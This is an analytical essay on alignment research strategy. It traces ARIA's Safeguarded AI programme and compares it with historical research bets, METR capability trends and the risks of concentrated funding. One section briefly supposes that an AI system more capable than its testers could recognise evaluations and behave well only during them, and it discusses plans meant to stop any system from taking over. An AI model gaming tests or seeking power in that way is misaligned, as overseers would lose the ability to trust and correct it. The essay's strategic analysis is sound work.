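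Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Around that time, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably not select any team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible but quickly agreed. ARIA's chief executive approved the decision in a call, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

A few people stopped a large part of the programme before it had cost much. OpenAI, by contrast, left its Superalignment team in place while executives refused the team's requests for the computing power the company had promised. ARIA's speed was hard on the applicants, who had spent months on their proposals.

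The original timetable is another reason to think the decision was sensible, though Dalrymple did not mention it. The teams building the tools were due to finish in August or September 2027, so the machine-learning organisation would have had the completed software for only about four months before the programme ended. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had problems with a similar chain of dependent parts. However, ARIA had also expected the organisation to maintain the software afterwards, and the cancellation left nobody responsible for doing so.

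At about the same time, Dalrymple narrowed the mathematical work from a variety of theories to a few. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post by the mathematician John Baez, reports that many teams had been designing ways to describe complex systems, and that one researcher was supposed to combine them. Dalrymple kept only a few teams on the main project and let the others work on whatever they liked. He kept the core software, one general framework for building systems out of smaller parts, and some example applications.

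### What survived in the second thesis

In 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. That May, Ammann published a second programme thesis in *Safeguarded AI*.

The programme kept its work on the tools, with more money and a wider purpose. Ammann wants large numbers of AI agents to write models, specifications and proofs together, in a shared database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes the check. She compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most business databases. The tools should still be able to describe physical systems, uncertainty and neural networks, so someone could eventually use them to build a gatekeeper for a power grid.

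Ammann writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will instead try to improve "societal resilience" by making important systems harder to attack or break. ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications such as energy, while letting existing projects finish. It said AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safe way to use dangerous models does not protect people if anyone can obtain such a model and use it unsafely.

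Dalrymple's views changed even more. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, partly because recent models seem to him to be getting wiser. He no longer thinks a worldwide agreement to slow down is realistic, and expects well-behaved AI systems to use formal proofs to cooperate against rogue ones. An organisation built entirely around his 2024 vision would have had to decide whether to follow him, whereas ARIA could appoint someone else and keep the parts it still wanted.

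Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application. In May 2026 ARIA announced £20 million for it in another call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). It is easier to prove how software will behave than how a power grid will, because people designed the software and can specify its possible behaviour much more completely. An earlier DARPA programme had shown that software with such proofs could withstand determined attacks, even when it ran on a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who managed that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

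The obstacle to proving software correct had always been the labour it took. Verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or one person-year for roughly every 340 lines. ARIA expects AI to do most of this work. On one large set of test problems, language models could write a program and prove it correct for 82% of specifications in one programming language, but only 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use.

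ARIA plans to fund three to six "blue teams", with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build and verify software, and one "red team" to attack it. They will work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attacks, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The red team is needed because a specification can be incomplete, and an attacker might exploit something nobody thought to rule out. The short cycles let ARIA raise its targets as AI improves, whereas the cancelled award would have committed one organisation to two years of work.

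### Results by late 2026

The programme has not yet shown that a gatekeeper works in practice. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that began work on applications. One of ARIA's teams, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. This is useful preparation for a working system with a guarantee. Dalrymple expects usable tools by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

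The cybersecurity work has barely begun. ARIA closed the first round of applications in July 2026 and intended projects to start in September, but its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, says ARIA will name the successful teams "in the coming months". Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the deadline for the next round.

Meanwhile, companies have advanced quickly. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified the code that encrypts messages in the private messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, including a description of how the processor carries out each instruction. The agents checked the finished program that a phone would run, which also rules out errors made when a computer translates the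 programmers' code. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that the project took four weeks.

In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes several start-ups with the same aim, as well as work at Anthropic and OpenAI. He notes that someone must still specify how a program should behave before an AI can prove anything about it, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the program.

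### Whether the model worked

The Signal result supports Dalrymple's forecast, at least for searching for proofs. By late 2026, an £18 million non-profit less than a year old would have been competing with Google's agents on that task. The result is weaker evidence about the organisation's other tasks, such as modelling physical systems and training controllers that can pass a check.

The same result suggests that, under ARIA's new plan, a blue team of two to four people may spend a year verifying software that a large company could verify in a month. ARIA has a stronger case for funding the verification of software that companies have little reason to protect, or tools for systems whose behaviour is uncertain, such as those that depend on the wind, which cannot be defined as precisely as a processor's instructions.

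The programme has gone fairly well as a trial of the ARPA model. Its director had a strong personal thesis, noticed that the world was changing faster than he had assumed, and stopped a project he had designed. The programme then continued without him in charge, as ARPA's computing office did after Licklider left. ARIA published both theses, so outsiders can see what changed and why, which they can't do for MIRI's private research.

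However, progress outside the programme did overtake the original bet. ARIA has kept the tools but no longer expects the programme to lead the world to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. The programme also didn't test most of the sceptical claims it had set out to refute. ARIA cancelled the work meant to show that a provably safe controller could compete with an ordinary one, and the funding round meant to put one into use in a physical system. We therefore know little more than we did in 2024 about whether Dalrymple's design would work. As with Anthropic's interpretability work, an organisation that is free to change course can replace a difficult aim with an easier one. ARIA limits this risk by ending the programme in 2027, when Ammann will have to show what the tools can do.

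The change was also easier because ARIA had not yet awarded the £18 million intended for a non-profit. If ARIA had chosen a winner a year earlier, the new organisation would have had staff, a board and a mission built around one agenda when Dalrymple concluded that ordinary AI models would soon do much of its work. He could have recommended ending the grant, but the organisation's staff and board would have had strong reasons to disagree.

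## How alignment differs from the precedents

Dalrymple was committed to one idea, but ARIA was funding others as well. In most of the eight cases, the person who believed in an idea likewise worked for, or took money from, a body that was backing other ideas. (Hinton and Lenat have a row each, since their case compares two bets.)

| Bet | Who held the conviction | Who held the portfolio | How long it lasted | Feedback | Who could stop it | Outcome |
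|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA's computer network | Licklider, then his successors | ARPA | About 6 years from memo to first message | Working machines | ARPA's director | The ARPANET |
| The transistor | Kelly and Shockley's group | Bell Labs | 11 years to a working device, almost 30 to a large electronic exchange | Measurements of current | Research managers | Success |
| Neural networks | Hinton | Universities and funders | About 40 years | Public tests, such as ImageNet | Each funder, for its own share | Success |
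| Cyc | Lenat | Nobody inside Cycorp | 39 years under Lenat | Few public tests | Lenat | Some customers, but no general common sense |
| Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike | OpenAI | 10 months | Experiments on current models | OpenAI's executives | Closed early, with related work continuing at Anthropic |
| MIRI's new directions | Soares and Yudkowsky | MIRI, on a small scale | Under 4 years | Mainly the researchers' own sense of progress | MIRI's leaders | "Largely failed" |
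| Cognitive emulation | Conjecture's founders | Nobody inside Conjecture | About 3 years | Few public results | The founders | Not achieved |
| Interpretability | Teams led by Olah and Nanda | Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Since 2021 at Anthropic | Practical tasks and planted problems | The teams and their companies | Useful tools, but not reliable detection |
| Safeguarded AI | Dalrymple, then Ammann | ARIA | Since 2024, due to end in 2027 | Progress in ordinary AI models | ARIA's leaders | Main award cancelled, tools continuing |

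The ARPANET, the transistor and neural networks are the clear successes. In all three, a few people stayed with an idea for years while others funded the alternatives. They could also test parts of the idea on real machines long before finishing, and other people could contribute without sharing all of the founder's beliefs.

That combination doesn't guarantee success. The Superalignment team and Safeguarded AI also belonged to organisations with other projects, and both ran experiments or built tools that outsiders could examine. Cyc and cognitive emulation were their organisations' only agendas and fell short, but two failures are not much evidence. The three successes are also a biased sample, because people remember them for having succeeded.

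An alignment organisation could copy the arrangement and still get worse results, because aligning AI differs in several ways from building a telephone amplifier or a computer network.

### Success may be hard to recognise

Brattain and Bardeen could measure whether their piece of germanium amplified a signal, but an alignment researcher may train a system that passes every test and still not know whether it is aligned. If the system is more capable than the people testing it, it might recognise the tests and behave well only during them, or make mistakes that nobody can spot.

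In a 2026 online discussion, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI whose output people can't easily check, sketched a plan in which developers would build a series of increasingly capable systems. One requirement was that none of them successfully takes over. A former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher objected that this requirement gives developers no measure of how close they are to a takeover, so a bad plan would look the same as a good one until it failed. The researcher suggested asking instead whether each system gains more power on its own behalf than people gain from using it, but admitted that control is difficult to define.

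Defenders of the step-by-step plan can reply that developers only have to check a system slightly more capable than the last, with the last one's help, rather than one vastly more capable than themselves, and that they can practise on systems in which they have deliberately planted a problem. This is reasonable if the steps are small and there is time between them. But as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, when AI speeds up AI research, developers have less time to check each new model before it helps build the next.

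Poor feedback makes commitment riskier, since nobody can tell when to stop. But it also removes an advantage of spreading effort. In the earlier model, ten agendas beat one largely because the laboratory could keep the best of the ten results. If it must choose among them blindly, it gets an average agenda with a tenth of the budget. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.3, that is worth 1.5 on average, compared with 3.0 for one fully funded agenda.

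Spreading effort across ten methods still helps if developers can use them all together, because nobody has to identify the best one. But the methods can come from ten different laboratories, so weak feedback is a strong argument against the whole field choosing one agenda and a much weaker one against a single organisation doing so.

### A slow bet may mature too late

Alignment researchers may have far less time than Bell Labs did. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as 50%.

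*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models have since reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. At that rate, it would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. A ten-year research agenda that started today would then still have about eight years to go.

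The trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the human experts took. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But when horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves the date of reaching a given horizon by only about four months.

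There is more doubt about what the horizons mean for real work. METR (2026) points out that the tasks in one of its main sets are all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle much shorter tasks inside AI companies than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is far short of completing half of all 27-hour tasks.

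Starting from three hours instead of 27 would add about 11 months to the calculation if the doubling time stayed the same, and more if Naam is right. But agents are also improving on real research tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

AI is also speeding up its own development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that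 progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The hardest parts of alignment are such tasks, so AI could become dangerous faster than it becomes useful for making AI safe.

Advocates of patience reply that if a problem takes ten years to solve, people need to start now, whatever the deadline. Some add that even unfinished work can be valuable, because when companies later run into the problem, they can learn from it which approaches don't work, and because AI systems may be able to finish the research.

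How much this matters depends on how soon a solution is likely to be needed. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it will be needed within five years and a 30% chance that it won't be needed for more than ten. A ten-year agenda that is useful only when complete can help only in the second case, so to be the better bet, its chance of success has to be more than three times that of an equally valuable three-year agenda. An organisation that commits entirely to slow work needs a very good reason to think its agenda is that much more likely to succeed.

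Short deadlines do not weaken the case for concentrating on a quick agenda, and may strengthen it, since there is no time to try several agendas one after another. The field as a whole should still keep some slow agendas going, because they may be the ones that matter if powerful AI takes longer than most people expect.

### Failed bets can do harm

The usual argument for funding long shots assumes that a failure costs only the money. *Hits-Based Giving* made this argument for charity, and *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* develops it with figures from venture capital. In the most successful funds, about 20% of the deals produced 90% of the returns. These funds lost money on more of their deals than some less successful funds did, but their biggest successes returned about 70 times the investment, compared with 20 times at an average fund. (The essay recommends backing a wide range of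 risky projects, so even on its own terms it does not support a single bet.)

A reader of the essay objected that a prospector can't find "a negative amount of gold", but a safety project can make a catastrophe more likely. It might speed up AI development, reveal dangerous information or intensify competition between companies.

Even a small amount of harm from failure can make a high-risk agenda harmful on average. Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If failure does no harm, the agenda reduces the risk by half a point on average. If failure raises the risk by 0.6 points, the agenda slightly increases the risk on average, and backing ten such agendas would increase it more.

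The former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher thinks much alignment work has had this effect, and sets out the evidence in a long history of the field. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed it partly as a step towards supervising more capable systems. All three companies first made their language models larger and then used RLHF to turn them into assistants.

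RLHF also made the models much better products. At OpenAI, raters preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from a model more than 100 times its size that had learned only from example answers. Another OpenAI project taught a model to browse the internet, and some of its supporters argued that looking things up would make models more honest. That project was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

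The history is particularly critical of arguments about "overhangs". An overhang is a build-up of unused resources, such as computer chips, that would let AI advance very suddenly once someone learned how to use them. Some safety researchers argued that faster progress now would use up these resources and make later progress smoother. According to the history, people could use this reasoning to justify speeding up whatever they already wanted to work on.

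Its author argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, and that the field failed to hold them to account. The author doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world overall.

The history drew several objections:

- One reader said that the people it criticised had never thought speeding up AI was harmless, only that other benefits outweighed the harm. To show that they were wrong, somebody would have to estimate both.
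- Others defended the argument about overhangs. Starting earlier brings powerful AI sooner, but it may also give researchers more months with systems that are close to dangerous, which is when they can learn most.
- Another reader argued that if everyone who fears a catastrophe leaves the companies, the people who remain will be those who don't fear one.
- Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without it. OpenAI's comparison of the two models makes this harder to believe.

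The history shows convincingly that safety work helped create commercial AI. It can't show that the world would be safer without that work, because companies might have developed the same methods a year or two later for commercial reasons. Its strongest point is that a researcher who believes in an agenda can usually find a reason to think speeding up AI will help in the end, and an organisation built around that agenda has nobody whose job is to disagree.

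Researchers get little credit for withholding ideas out of caution. A member of Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group in Prague, recalls that in early 2023 the group discussed why language models made poor agents and how to improve them. It kept these ideas to itself because they might have made AI more powerful, and then had trouble raising money and keeping staff for the next two years.

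Safety work can also do harm by giving false assurance. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a child, so a company has to fix that problem before it can sell the robot. If the fix works only on today's robots, it might encourage the company to release a more capable model with a hidden flaw. Most fixes will do some good if failures get worse gradually as systems become more capable, but if failures appear suddenly, a series of successful products could persuade people to trust a system they shouldn't.

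The possibility of harm weakens the case for concentration at both levels. It is also a reason to choose a portfolio carefully, favouring agendas that would do little damage if they failed and organisations in which an outsider can stop the work.

### One success may not be enough

A venture capitalist who earns 70 times the investment on one company can ignore the ones that failed. Alignment may be more like making a ship watertight, where repairing one hole perfectly doesn't help much if there are others.

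Suppose an AI system could fail disastrously in five independent ways, each with a probability of 10%. The chance of at least one disaster is 41%. A research agenda that completely removes one of the five dangers reduces this to 34%. Halving all five reduces it to 23%, so partial success on every problem is worth more than complete success on one.

Advocates of a single bet can answer that some agendas are meant to address every danger at once. Dalrymple's gatekeeper would have blocked any action that broke its safety specification, whatever the cause. OpenAI wanted its automated researcher to solve the problems that people had not. If such an agenda worked, one success could be enough. But these agendas are more ambitious than work on a single danger, and people can easily overestimate how much they cover. A gatekeeper, for example, would not constrain the AI of a company that chose not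 to use one.

The need to cover every serious danger is a strong reason for the field to diversify, but hardly a reason for each organisation to do so, since five specialised laboratories could take one danger each. This division works only if no serious danger is neglected. Companies have good reason to fix the failures their customers notice, because those failures stop them from selling the product, so an independent organisation can often add more by concentrating on a danger that is harder to see.

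### Separate organisations can make the same bet

An organisation can reasonably specialise if others are pursuing different ideas, but separate organisations may still depend on the same assumption.

Suppose five organisations each have a 20% chance of solving alignment. If their chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will succeed. Now suppose all five rely on the same assumption, such as that future systems will closely resemble current ones, and it has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each has an independent 50% chance of success, and if it is false, all of them fail. Each organisation still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 39%.

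A sixth organisation that shared the assumption would raise that figure by less than one percentage point. A sixth whose idea did not depend on the assumption would raise it by about six points, even with only a 10% chance of success. So when the rest of the field is making similar bets, an organisation, like Kitcher's stubborn minority, can do more good by committing to an idea that looks worse but would fail for different reasons.

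Several features of the field encourage similar bets. It is small, and researchers often move between its main organisations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a "small world" of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risks. A few funders also have great influence. MIRI came to depend heavily on Open Philanthropy, and the group in Prague appears to have received most of its first $2 million or so from two funders, one of them Open Philanthropy under its new name. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported Conjecture's incubator, is closing. Its parent organisation is starting a new fund for work on transformative AI, with a full-time team, according to a notice on the forum that hosts *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*.

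People may also agree because the evidence is good. Most AI safety researchers now study neural networks because companies are building powerful AI out of them, and a field that ignored this for the sake of variety would waste a lot of effort. A field with few funders can also still be varied, since a funder can deliberately back people who disagree with it.

Correlation between organisations' bets weakens the case for concentration mainly at the field level. For an individual organisation, the effect depends on which bet it chooses, since it adds little to the field by committing to the most popular agenda but may add a lot by committing to a neglected one. Before relying on the field's variety, an organisation should ask which of its assumptions the others share.

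### Companies control the models

Bell Labs belonged to the company that owned the telephone network, and ARPA paid for the computers it wanted to connect. An independent alignment organisation usually owns neither the most capable models nor enough computing power to build them, so it needs help from companies whose interests may differ from its own.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how this can limit even a well-regarded outsider. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate concern, which was to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main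 conclusions and disclose the removals, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But Mother Jones notes that such access still depends on company policy. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation. An organisation that committed everything to studying one company's models would be in a weaker position, since the company could end that research by changing a policy.

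Money is another difficulty. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI coding agents a day in October, at customer prices, and that the top tenth by usage each used at least $23,000 worth. A thirty-person laboratory that spent the median amount on 250 working days a year would pay $18 million for agents alone, more than twice MIRI's largest annual budget.

Independent researchers have some ways around this. They can study open models, as Nanda did when he replicated Anthropic's workspace findings, or work on theory, which needs little computing power. Many results first appear in small models, so early research doesn't always need the best models. But those results may not carry over to commercial models. When Anthropic tried one of its automated researchers' leading methods on a commercial model, the results did not carry over.

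Moving the research inside a company solves the problem of access but lets the company end the research, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. This dependence weakens the case for any organisation to bet everything on an agenda that needs one company's permission. It also weakens the case for concentrating the field on such agendas, because policy changes at two or three companies could interrupt a large share of the research at once. Neither point applies to a theoretical agenda, or to one that researchers can test properly on open models.

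### AI makes trials cheaper, but not judgement

When Shockley's group tried an idea, skilled people had to build and measure every device by hand. AI agents can now do much of the equivalent work in machine learning. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial in which people used one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random, to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

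A computer can time a program, so everyone in that trial knew how well they were doing. AI systems have much more trouble when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most models had similarly struggled with the research proposals in *TASTE*.

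OpenAI found similar differences within ordinary research. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents struggle to plan experiments and that people sometimes have to correct a lot of work that appeared finished.

Judgement can then take up most of the time spent on research. Suppose testing an idea takes 90 days of routine work and 10 days of an experienced researcher's judgement. If AI cuts the routine work to 9 days, the total falls from 100 days to 19, and more than half of that is judgement. The same people can test about five times as many ideas as before. Even if the routine work took no time, they could test only ten times as many as before.

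When a problem has a reliable score, a laboratory can have AI agents try dozens of ideas, as Anthropic did, so committing a whole organisation to one bet is much harder to defend. Cheaper trials also let small groups across the field test agendas that nobody else has chosen, provided they can afford the agents.

When problems have no reliable score, experienced judgement is the scarce resource, and a team that divides it among twenty agendas may not understand any of them well enough to notice a subtle mistake. Advocates of commitment can fairly argue that such a team should concentrate its attention. AI may learn to judge research better, which would weaken that argument. Until it does, a laboratory of thirty people might reasonably have its AI agents try many ideas on the problems it can score, while its most experienced researchers spend most of their time on one or two questions it can't.
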